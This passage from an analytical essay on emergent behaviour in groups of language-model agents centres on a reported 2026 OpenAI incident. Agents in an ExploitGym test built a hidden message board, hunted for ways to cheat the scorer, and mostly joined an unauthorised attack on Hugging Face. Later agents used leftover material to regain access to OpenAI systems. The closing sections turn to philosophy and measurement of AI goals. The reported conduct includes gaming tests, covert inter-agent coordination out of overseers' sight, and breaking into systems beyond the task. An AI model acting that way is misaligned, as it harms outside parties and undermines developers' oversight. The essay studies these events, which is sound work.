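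Shulman also imagines two mistrustful countries forming an inspection team from copies loyal to each side. Regularly resetting the team to a saved state would stop it from using what it learned against the country it inspected. The resets would also erase anything the inspectors had learned about working together.

Operators of language-model agents face a similar trade-off. They can easily restore the agents' original contexts, but this erases any conventions the group has stored there, such as those of the naming-game groups. To keep a practice that developed during a run, they have to save the contexts after it has formed, which also saves any errors or unwanted habits that formed at the same time.

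### Where a copied pattern lies

Even a perfect copying method wouldn't show that a pattern lies in any individual agent. Suppose one file contains a random digit from 0 to 9, and a second contains the digit that brings their sum to 7, ignoring tens. If the first digit is 4, the second is 3. If the first is 9, the second is 8, because the sum is 17. Copying both files preserves the number 7, but neither file on its own gives any information about it.

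A group can divide up a procedure in a similar way. One agent's context may include an instruction to post finished work on a board, and another's an instruction to check whatever appears there. Copying both contexts and the board copies the procedure, although neither agent has the whole of it. The procedure does lie in all the parts together, but this means only that group behaviour supervenes on the joint state and the other inputs. It gives no reason to deny that the group has a pattern of its own.

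A perfect copy of an agent may also fail with new partners. Suppose deleting a request means that it is complete in one group and that it is cancelled in another. If an operator moves a copy of an agent from the first group into the second, its new partners may treat its finished jobs as cancelled and never look for the results.

An average score can hide this kind of failure. Under Feng and colleagues' scoring formula, a model whose groups score 0.9 with one set of partners and 0.3 with another can get the same 0.6 as a model whose groups always score 0.6. *AI: the swarm is here* similarly concludes about safety that a system built from individually tested components "is not necessarily a tested system".

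Some agents may adapt to new partners better than others. VentureBeat reports that Google researchers trained agents to infer other players' strategies from the history of their interactions, and that the agents reached stable cooperation in a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. A copy of such an agent would have the same ability to find a way of working with others, but might work differently in each group.

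To test whether a practice carries over, researchers could let one group develop it and then start several new groups. One would receive the old agents' notes, another the shared store, a third a written description of the practice, and a fourth a few of the old agents. A control group would receive nothing. The control is needed because a practice can return without anyone copying it, as may have happened on another message board of OpenAI agents, reported in the newsletter Import AI (2026). If control groups developed the practice as often as the others, the weights and the task would be enough to explain its return.

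## The agents that organised themselves at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI accidentally ran a rough version of this test. From May 2026, agents in its training runs left notes for one another on an internal server. In early July the company replaced the server, which erased the notes, and on 7 July it started a new set of agents. Within about a day they had a message board again. Around 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. There was no control group, so researchers can only infer the cause from the records.

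### Who examined the records

Three outside researchers have published the fullest account of how the agents organised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

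The researchers could not have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they left much of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These instances made mistakes that the researchers sometimes missed for a while, and the instances often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. This could make the agents look better organised than they were. Greenblatt later said that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be ringing alarm bells* (2026).

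OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The researchers say it removed nothing important except where they mark this in the text. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions because they did not want to deter companies from inviting outside investigators. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same month, covers the earlier notes and the models' training, but the outside researchers did not check its claims. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than any explanation of why an agent acted.

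### From a request for help to a board

The first known message on the server dates from 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach and left a note asking anyone who found the file to upload it. This case almost exactly matches the earlier "march.csv wanted" example.

The agents in July were taking a test called ExploitGym, which requires each agent to attack a given program through a given flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them apart, but they fetched software from the same server and could see traces of one another's requests. Some had impossible tasks because their assigned flaw could not be exploited. On the evening of 8 July, one such agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, noticed that it could create folders on the server and used a folder's name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188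 messages. By 13 July, the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task arrived. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes in an encoded file, and the second agent, which could run for much longer, then became the board's main coordinator.

### How the agents divided the work

While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other agents took on the same role. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, so the coordinator's influence went further than its own messages. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

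The agents also developed rules for sharing tools and files. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. It looked up how long an agent in a similar position had waited, announced a countdown, and put the file back when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead after nobody answered.

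Agents both reinvented the mailbox convention and copied it from the shared store. The first agent to announce a mailbox, on 9 July, never received a message in it. Some five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, made one because the main list had become too long. Within minutes it tried to reply to a different agent's mailbox but found none, since nobody else had adopted the idea yet. About eight hours after that, an agent inspected an existing mailbox, reasoned that it would be shorter than the main list, and copied the pattern. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. Reinvention was easier here than in the naming game because a mailbox, unlike the letter M, solves a problem.

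On 13 July, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically after an agent had posted under another's name by mistake. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

### What only the group could find out

A single agent could never see how its answer was scored, because its run ended when it submitted. In a group, an agent could arrange for a message to reach the board after it had submitted, and the others could read it. Wijk and colleagues therefore think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone. They add that the group never found the general way of cheating it was looking for, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Weak emergence is enough to explain all of this,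 since the group's extra knowledge comes from some runs continuing after others have ended.

Such experiments could make an agent fail its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little running time left and pressed them to volunteer. Some agents called this altruism in their reasoning, but many of them expected to fail anyway, because they thought that the scorer would reject their answers or that their tasks were impossible. One agent with plenty of time left agreed only after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task too high. These agents seem to have been much more willing to sacrifice their own tasks for the others when they had little chance of succeeding.

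A serious mistake also spread through the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers that the test expected. But after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by an unintended route. OpenAI ran no such check. (Words like "believe" are shorthand here, and whether an agent can literally have beliefs is a separate question.) PHASEONE10841 passed the mistake on to its successor, and hundreds of agents went on to work on a problem that didn't exist.

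They did better with another puzzle, the sudden restarts of their computing environments. One agent blamed a shortage of memory, but others reported restarts without any shortage, and the agents on the board dropped the idea. They probably did better because restarts kept happening and all the agents could compare them, whereas an agent could test the belief about the scorer only by submitting its answer, after which it was no longer there to see the result.

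### Why nearly all of them joined the attack

On 11 July one agent found a way into some of Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it and told the others on the board. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% soon joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. These agents had found the board and stayed there, often because they couldn't solve their tasks, so the figure doesn't apply to all the agents OpenAI had started.

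Such a rapid change looks like the cascades that Baumann and Starnini simulated, in which agents responded to how many of their contacts had shared a post. But hundreds of agents with the same weights, problem and news could also have made the same choice without paying attention to one another. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

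| Reason given for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents had a reason connected with their own task. But their motives came partly from the group, because they had learned of the opportunity from the board, which had also helped to spread the belief that made information about the scorer seem so valuable.

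Some agents did refer to the others' example. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Researchers could measure the effect of example by giving an agent only the news in some runs and adding in others that hundreds of agents had already joined.

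### Weights, context and the shared store

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI's models usually collaborate through an official tool that lets an agent start a few helpers and exchange messages with them. The 95% figure doesn't by itself show how much the weights mattered, because it also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI started. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour wasn't peculiar to one set of weights.

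The agents' tasks mattered a great deal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. These 198 were only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and surrounding software of the company's products. In some tests the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the tests don't isolate the effect of context, and they measured break-ins rather than cooperation. The results are still strong evidence that the training did not make such behaviour inevitable.

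Messages from other agents were also part of the context. Venkatesh Rao, in an essay written with AI assistance, points to an agent that had recognised the attack as unauthorised. It proceeded after another agent posted a "GO" with a deadline, which it treated as permission. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when a second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. Each case is a single run, so the agent might have done the same without the message. OpenAI could test this by replaying the call without the message. The outside researchers couldn't, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident.

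Without a shared store, agents with the same weights and the same impossible tasks would probably have made thousands of separate attempts to cheat. Material that earlier agents had left on the server also influenced agents running another internal model, which had different later training. On 19 July, those agents found the material and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems.

Everything in this account fits Step 2 of the deflationary argument, that a group consists of model outputs and their effects. But knowing the weights and starting contexts would not have been enough to predict which agent would lead. PHASEONE10841 could hand over its notes only because it was still running when the second agent found the board.

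### Why the board came back

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026), published before either investigation, presents the board's return as persistence by agents that found another way to post messages after OpenAI took away their ability to do so. But the July agents were new runs with fresh contexts, and OpenAI says the replacement server was empty, so anything that survived from the first board must have been in the weights.

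The board could also have returned without any such inheritance. Starting one takes a single agent that leaves a readable message, provided that others notice it. If each of $N$ agents does so with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one does is 86%. If training had made the habit ten times as common, it would be practically 100%. A new board was likely in either case, so its return is weak evidence of whether training had changed the weights. A small test would probably have missed the problem, because with 30 agents, even at the higher rate of 1 in 1,000 each, a board would have appeared only about 3% of the time.

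Some agents in the July test had set up a separate, less popular board by another method about five hours before PHASEONE10841 posted its first message. In its written reasoning, PHASEONE10841 presented the use of folder names as a discovery. Neither fact rules out an influence from training, since a habit stored in the weights does not have to show up as a memory.

OpenAI thinks training did contribute. According to its report, agents in training sometimes wrote notes in shared places, often as memory for themselves. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were there, and began to use the same places to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says it probably began when models applied what they had learned with the official collaboration tool in settings where it wasn't available. The main model was in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI says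 this kind of learning "likely" made the idea of a board more obvious to the agents in July.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries a task, and training makes its moves more likely if the attempt earns a reward. The simplest textbook rule for changing the weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x;\ \theta)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\eta$ sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction in which changing the weights makes the output $y$ more likely in context $x$. Suppose an agent looks for notes, finds one that helps and completes its task. The reward makes the whole successful sequence more likely, including the search for notes. The context $x$ contains text that another agent wrote, so what a group does can change the weights of the next model. OpenAI's actual training rule is surely more complicated, but any method that rewards successful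 runs can have this effect.

If OpenAI is right, the weights in July were partly a result of how agents had behaved together in May and June, which makes it harder to explain the group's behaviour by its weights.

The evidence that training strengthened the habit is mixed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. So agents don't seem to have learned to contact one another more often during that run, though they may have learned to do more when they did. A better test would run a version of the model from before May and one from July many times each, with the same tasks and an empty server.

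The particular conventions of the first board are less likely to have survived in the weights, since agents wrote its messages as text in files, whereas the July board used folder names. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the July board still in place and began signing messages as their predecessors had, which they could do by copying what they read there.

### Why activity fell

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Activity then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the runs, because no agent had mentioned a time when many of them would run out of budget.

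Many ordinary members disappeared at the same time as the coordinators, and fewer agents would send fewer messages even if the coordinators had been useless, so the fall in messages does not show that the group depended on its leaders. The agents had also failed to learn what they wanted to know about the scorer from the attack. The main coordinator had earlier sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and it appeared to lose interest when they found none. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall to both the lost runs and the lack of useful results.

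Most other projects on the board also became much less active on 12 and 13 July, which disappointment with Hugging Face would not easily explain. The loss of agents therefore seems to have been the larger cause. To isolate the effect of losing coordinators, we would need to compare how much the surviving agents did before and after the loss, preferably between projects that had lost their coordinators and projects that hadn't. Another agent was coordinating work on 13 July, so at least part of the role could be taken over.

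### Civilisations or prompt loops

Dwarkesh Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes the events as the rise and fall of three secret AI civilisations. The first lasted from May to 4 July, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems. Patel begins his account with the training, in which OpenAI taught a model to collaborate and persist. His comparison to civilisations is partly apt, because agents did leave knowledge and conventions to later agents.

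The word "civilisation" obscures a difference between the two successions. Between the first and the second, OpenAI erased the shared store, so only the weights could carry anything over. Between the second and the third, many of the agents were gone but the store remained. Rao objects that the comparison also adds properties without evidence, including excitement, political leadership and a subjective sense of time. He calls this narrative overcompletion. The criticism is fair, especially for claims about experience, which message counts can't support.

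Newport distrusts the quotations that the more dramatic accounts rely on, because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer and may imitate stories about rogue AI. He thinks presenting selected excerpts as signs of a malicious group "borders on research malpractice".

This objection counts heavily against the table of reasons for joining the attack, but much less against the findings about organisation, which rest mainly on who sent messages to whom and what the agents did next. Newport's own explanation of reasoning models also limits the objection. The written reasoning stays in the context and lets the model use intermediate results, so it can affect an action even when it explains the action badly. Rao proposes testing this by changing what an agent has written, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and seeing whether its later actions change. If they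 stay the same when the text is replaced with a phrase like "working on it", the original words had no effect.

Newport also compares a long series of prompts to a game of telephone, in which the original goal becomes garbled. One of his readers replied that the agents pursued a few technical goals intelligently and persistently. Both descriptions fit the search for a way around the imaginary scorer, because the agents organised it in response to a mistake they had passed on to one another.

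In his correction, Newport concedes that training for cooperation may have made the communication between the loops somewhat expected. One reader asked why anyone should call collaboration emergent in a model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate. Another replied that delegating to helpers is different from organising hundreds of agents that have separate tasks and no manager. They were partly arguing about different things, because training can explain why the agents were ready to cooperate, but not why this group had mailboxes or why one agent became its main coordinator.

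Rao separates three claims that are often conflated in such arguments. He thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves and, to a significant degree, organised themselves, but that nobody has shown that they invented an independent final goal. The evidence supports him on planning. Nearly all the agents' work was aimed at passing OpenAI's test, and the closest thing to an exception to that goal is the help that agents gave others to their own disadvantage. No person appointed the coordinator or wrote the rules about vetoes. But OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, and had probably rewarded the use of improvised channels unintentionally, so the agents organised themselves only in the sense that nobody was instructing them to at the time.

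## Whether something that computes a function can have goals

Asking whether the OpenAI agents invented a final goal of their own assumes that they had goals at all. Some people reject that assumption because a model's output is only a function of its weights and context. They reason that since a function doesn't want anything, an agent built on one doesn't either.

### The agent function

Computer scientists use functions to describe what agents do. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe an agent's behaviour by its agent function, which assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, meaning everything the agent has sensed so far. If $P^*$ is the set of all such histories and $A$ is the set of actions, then

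$$f: P^* \to A$$

An instance of a language model fits this description. Its percepts are the user's messages and the results of its commands, and its context records them. If an agent acts partly at random, the function gives a probability for each action instead of a single action, like the response functions in the group experiments.

An instance can compute a function from inputs to actions and still be an agent under the textbook definition. Meeting that definition doesn't show that the instance has goals, since a thermostat also meets it.

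The inference also proves too much, because it applies to people. Let $b$ be the complete physical state of a person's body, $s$ whatever reaches the senses, and $u$ any chance events in the nervous system. If the body obeys physical laws, the person's next action is

$$a = H(b, s, u)$$

This has the same form as $y = F(\theta, x, u)$, the equation for a model's output. If that form rules out goals, then a person searching a coat for keys does not have the goal of finding them.

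Some people would accept that conclusion, and others would deny that physical states determine what people do. One could also argue that only something with feelings can want anything, and that language models have no feelings. That may be right, and tests of behaviour or internal organisation can't settle it. But that argument doesn't depend on whether weights and context determine what a model does.

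### Lookup tables and general methods

A better objection is that it matters how a system computes its function. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation lasting up to an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It converses as sensibly as the people who compiled the conversations, but only by searching. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

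The same seems true of goals. A table could list every command an instance would give while looking for march.csv, but the people who filled in the table would have done all the planning. Its entries would be separate, so changing one would leave the others as they were, and nothing in the machine would connect them to the aim of reporting a total.

A real language model can't be a table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts just 20 tokens long is

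$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

Even if only one in a billion billion of these made sense, about $10^{76}$ would be left. A model has at most some trillions of weights, so it has to use the same weights for enormous numbers of contexts that nobody has written.

It might still do so by memorising many answers and covering the gaps with crude rules. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) answers this suspicion with two experiments. In one, a network learned modular addition, which starts again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. At first it got the training examples right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples it did well on both, and the researchers found that it had learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers. In the other, a model learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Othello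 has four possible opening moves, and the researchers excluded from the training every game that began with a particular one of them. The model played these games as well as the others.

Both networks learned one narrow task, so the experiments show what training can produce, not what any particular agent does. A system can also have a general method without having a goal, as a calculator does when it adds numbers nobody has added before. Having a goal seems to require that information about an outcome affects many different choices together. For example, if an instance learns that the user needs the total in euros, this should change which column it reads, whether it looks up an exchange rate, and what it reports.

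### Predicting an instance by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them, an approach he called the intentional stance. Interpretationists think that if this assumption best explains sufficiently complex behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and goals. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals.

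The instance looking for march.csv is easy to predict in this way. If its goal is to report the total and it believes the file is in the folder, one would expect it to open the file and, if the file is missing, to search elsewhere or ask the user. Anyone can make these predictions without seeing the weights, whereas calculating the output from the weights takes billions of operations.

The intentional stance is more useful for some things than for others. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. Saying that the rock wants to stop the water doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its size and position.

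A stricter view requires more than useful predictions. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) considers two conditions for agency essentially equivalent. One is that it is useful to describe the system as having beliefs and goals. The other is that the system adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. They don't look equivalent, because it is very useful to assume that a chess program wants to win, yet the program can only play chess. Our march.csv instance clearly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on how it behaves in many other situations.

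Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents provide striking evidence of goals, because these agents divide a large objective into smaller ones, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But they also think the case is complicated, because the user sets the objective, each session starts without memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour may come from a mix of competing influences rather than a coherent set of desires.

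The first two complications seem minor. An accountant who adds up a column because a client asked still has the goal of getting the total right, and a goal that lasts for one afternoon can explain what somebody does that afternoon. The patchwork is more serious, because if an instance pursues accuracy in one step and speed in the next for no discernible reason, attributing either goal to it won't help much in predicting what it does.

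Block's machine would also pass a test based only on predicting behaviour. An interpretationist has to either accept that the machine has goals or add a requirement about what happens inside it.

### What is inside the model

Representationalists, such as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. In the Othello experiment, researchers trained small separate programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity and tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, although the model had never received a description of a board.

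A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model might not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also rely on studies in which a model's outputs depended on its internal states. They conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

A goal would need an internal state that represents an outcome and steers actions towards it. Researchers could look for one in the march.csv instance while it works. If they found a state that seemed to represent the total and changed it to represent the largest entry, the later commands and the answer should change to match. If only the wording of the answer changed, the state would be a poor candidate for a goal. Researchers can run this test because they have complete access to a model's internal activity. It could be difficult in practice, since the request also remains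 in the context and the model can draw on it again for every token.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone who has a belief ought to change it when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. It follows that a system that can't respond to evidence in this way has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model with fixed weights can still respond to new evidence in its context. When the user puts march.csv in the folder and says so, the instance stops behaving as if the file were missing, without any change to its weights. Helton's argument may still count against saying that the weights alone contain beliefs.

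### Changing the consequences of an action

Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test that defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock in the pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

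They illustrate the test with a mouse that can go left or right over ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenters instead usually put the cheese on the left, so $q = 0.1$. The chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that $p = 0.25$.

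The test can also separate what the mouse wants from what it only uses to get it. The mouse's position matters to it only as a way to get the cheese, so if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it has no reason to react to changes in the ice.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post that treats models as systems that predict their own actions, omits this distinction from its definition of a goal. It defines a goal as something that an agent expects to happen and that depends on its actions, such as being hydrated after drinking a glass of water. By this definition, being sweaty is one of a runner's goals, because the runner expects to be sweaty after a run and this depends on running. The causal test gives the better answer that being sweaty is not a goal, since the runner would still go out if running stopped causing sweat.

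Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents after training, because their behaviour no longer adapts. A thermostat is not an agent for the same reason. If someone turned the heater into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent, since designers who knew about the change would have built it differently.

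A language-model instance has frozen weights too, but its context can include information about the change. Suppose an instance has to keep a report until next week. According to its instructions, the system empties folder A every night and leaves folder B alone, so it saves the report in B. If researchers swap what happens to the two folders and update the instructions, an instance that is trying to preserve the report will save it in A. The test would be harder to pass by matching words in the instructions if the instance had to find out which folder is emptied from a log of deleted files instead.

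Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their test depends on which variables a researcher includes. If the researcher treats the fate of the folders as a fact about the world and asks how the instance's choices respond to it, many instances would probably pass. But nothing can count as a change in the instance's rule if the researcher treats every possible context as an input to one fixed rule. On that description, one could object that the instance hasn't adapted, because the same function from contexts to actions has received a different context. One could describe a person in the same way, as a body in a certain state that hears some news.

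The July incident came close to a natural version of this test, since agents were more willing to sacrifice their own tasks for the others when they expected to fail anyway. Agents whose goal was to complete their own tasks would behave this way. However, nobody varied the agents' chances of success while holding everything else the same. A cleaner experiment would give some agents convincing evidence that no scorer read their transcripts. If they were attacking Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, most of them should stop.

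Many such tests together can reveal what an agent takes into account when it chooses. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the example of a doctor whose patients may have either of two diseases. By changing how common the diseases are and watching how the doctor's treatments adapt, an observer can work out how the diseases are related without observing the diseases directly. In simulations, this method was highly accurate even when the agent often made poor choices. A large enough table of stored responses could pass the same tests, but that explanation becomes less plausible the more kinds of change a system copes with.

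Failing to adapt doesn't always show that a goal is missing. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method works assumes that agents always choose the best available action, which real agents don't. An instance might be trying to preserve the report but fail to adapt because it misread the log.

### Measuring how fully an agent pursues a task

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Their measure of goal-directedness compares an agent's average result with what it would achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

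$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{c}^*] - \mathbb{E}[R_{0}]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]$ is the agent's average result, $\mathbb{E}[R_0]$ is the average result of acting at random, and $\mathbb{E}[R_c^*]$ is the best average result possible with abilities $c$. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

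For example, suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so choosing at random gives 16 cm on average. One model can measure blocks well enough to average 17.8 cm but actually averages 17.2 cm. Its score is

$$\frac{17.2 - 16}{17.8 - 16} \approx 0.67$$

A second model measures so inaccurately that its towers could average at most 17.2 cm, and they reach that average. It therefore scores 1, although its towers are no taller than the first model's.

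In the real experiments, the models worked with three to five simulated blocks and could measure each as often as they liked. One measurement of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm, but the average of 25 would be off by only 0.2 cm. The researchers separately tested how well each model could measure when its whole task was to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers the model would build if it measured that well during the larger task.

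Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest overall, but even they seemed somewhat less than fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring.

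The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about each model. Instructions also had some effect, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it scored far below what its measuring ability would have allowed.

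These models are much weaker than the ones in the July incident, so we can't infer much about current agents from their scores. A low score also doesn't mean that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and training may have given them other goals, such as keeping answers short.

A high score does not prove that a system has a goal. A simple script that measured every block 25 times and stacked the two tallest could score 1. If the task changed to building the shortest tower, the script would still stack the two tallest blocks, while an instance that received the new request would probably change its behavior. The score is most informative about systems that also pass a causal test.

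Persistence is another possible sign of a goal. The researchers tested it with a tower that fell down once it reached a certain height, and most of the models that scored highly on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild it. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output when measuring, so taking a hundred measurements may be a sign that a model is stuck rather than pursuing a goal.

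### How stable a goal has to be

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. They think an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent during a run, persist from one run to the next, and behave consistently. Language-model agents have difficulty meeting these conditions, they say, because the underlying model keeps no record of earlier calls, draws its outputs at random, reacts strongly to small changes in wording, and receives everything as text.

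The model lacks a record, but an instance of it has a context that grows as it works. Perrier and Bennett correctly reply that a memory file is just more context and never updates the model, but they don't explain why a goal would have to be stored in the weights. The instances on the simulated island kept part of what they had learned in their notes. Such notes make an instance unusually easy to tamper with, though, which is a good reason to be careful about trusting it.

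Random variation is a problem only if it affects the outcome that the goal is supposed to explain. Suppose researchers run the march.csv task 100 times. The instance lists the folder first in 60 runs and searches by file name in the other 40, but it reports the right total in 97 of the 100. If instead it reported the total in 40 runs, wrote a poem in 30 and deleted the file in 30, the goal of reporting the total would explain its behavior poorly.

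An agent that receives everything as text can also make mistakes, for instance if a tool reports that it saved a file when it didn't. But a manager who runs a warehouse by telephone depends on reports that may be wrong too, and can still have the goal of filling an order.

The strongest part of the case against language models having goals is their sensitivity to wording. Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt may change a model's behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals, so an instance that plays chess has no interest in the poetry that another instance wrote. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce different behaviour in different sessions.

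The second reply is too easy unless someone says in advance what would please the user, because almost any answer might please somebody. The first is more promising, but it works only if the goal is stable within a session. Replacing "add up" with "total" in the request shouldn't change what an instance is trying to do. A broken tool or an irrelevant message halfway through shouldn't change it either, but a message that the user no longer needs the total should.

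A goal therefore needs to last as long as the actions it explains, and to survive changes that are irrelevant to it. It doesn't need to last forever or appear in every instance of a model. Many of the July agents kept looking for ways around the imaginary scorer despite repeated restarts of their computing environments. That aim was stable enough to explain much of what they did over those days.

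Perrier and Bennett ask for more than this partly because they care about trust. A bank that lets an agent make payments needs to know that the agent will behave the same way next month, after its memory has filled up and a customer has phrased a request oddly. An agent that pursues one goal today and another tomorrow would fail the bank's requirements, although it would have a goal on both days. They also accept that how far these problems undermine agency is largely an empirical question, and they propose measuring it before and after companies deploy agents.

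### Goals from training and goals from the situation

Even a stable goal may come mainly from the prompt. Researchers can test this by varying the context and the weights separately. For example, they could give two models the same accounts with different prompts, and record how often each model checks the figures against the original invoices.

| | Instructions ask for checking | Instructions don't mention checking |
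|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% |
| Model B | 95% | 5% |

Someone who tested the models only with the first set of instructions would find no difference. The second set shows that Model B checks because the instructions say so, while Model A has a tendency to check that comes from its training. Model A might still stop in other circumstances, for example if checking took an hour, so it is better to test the models in several contexts than in only two.

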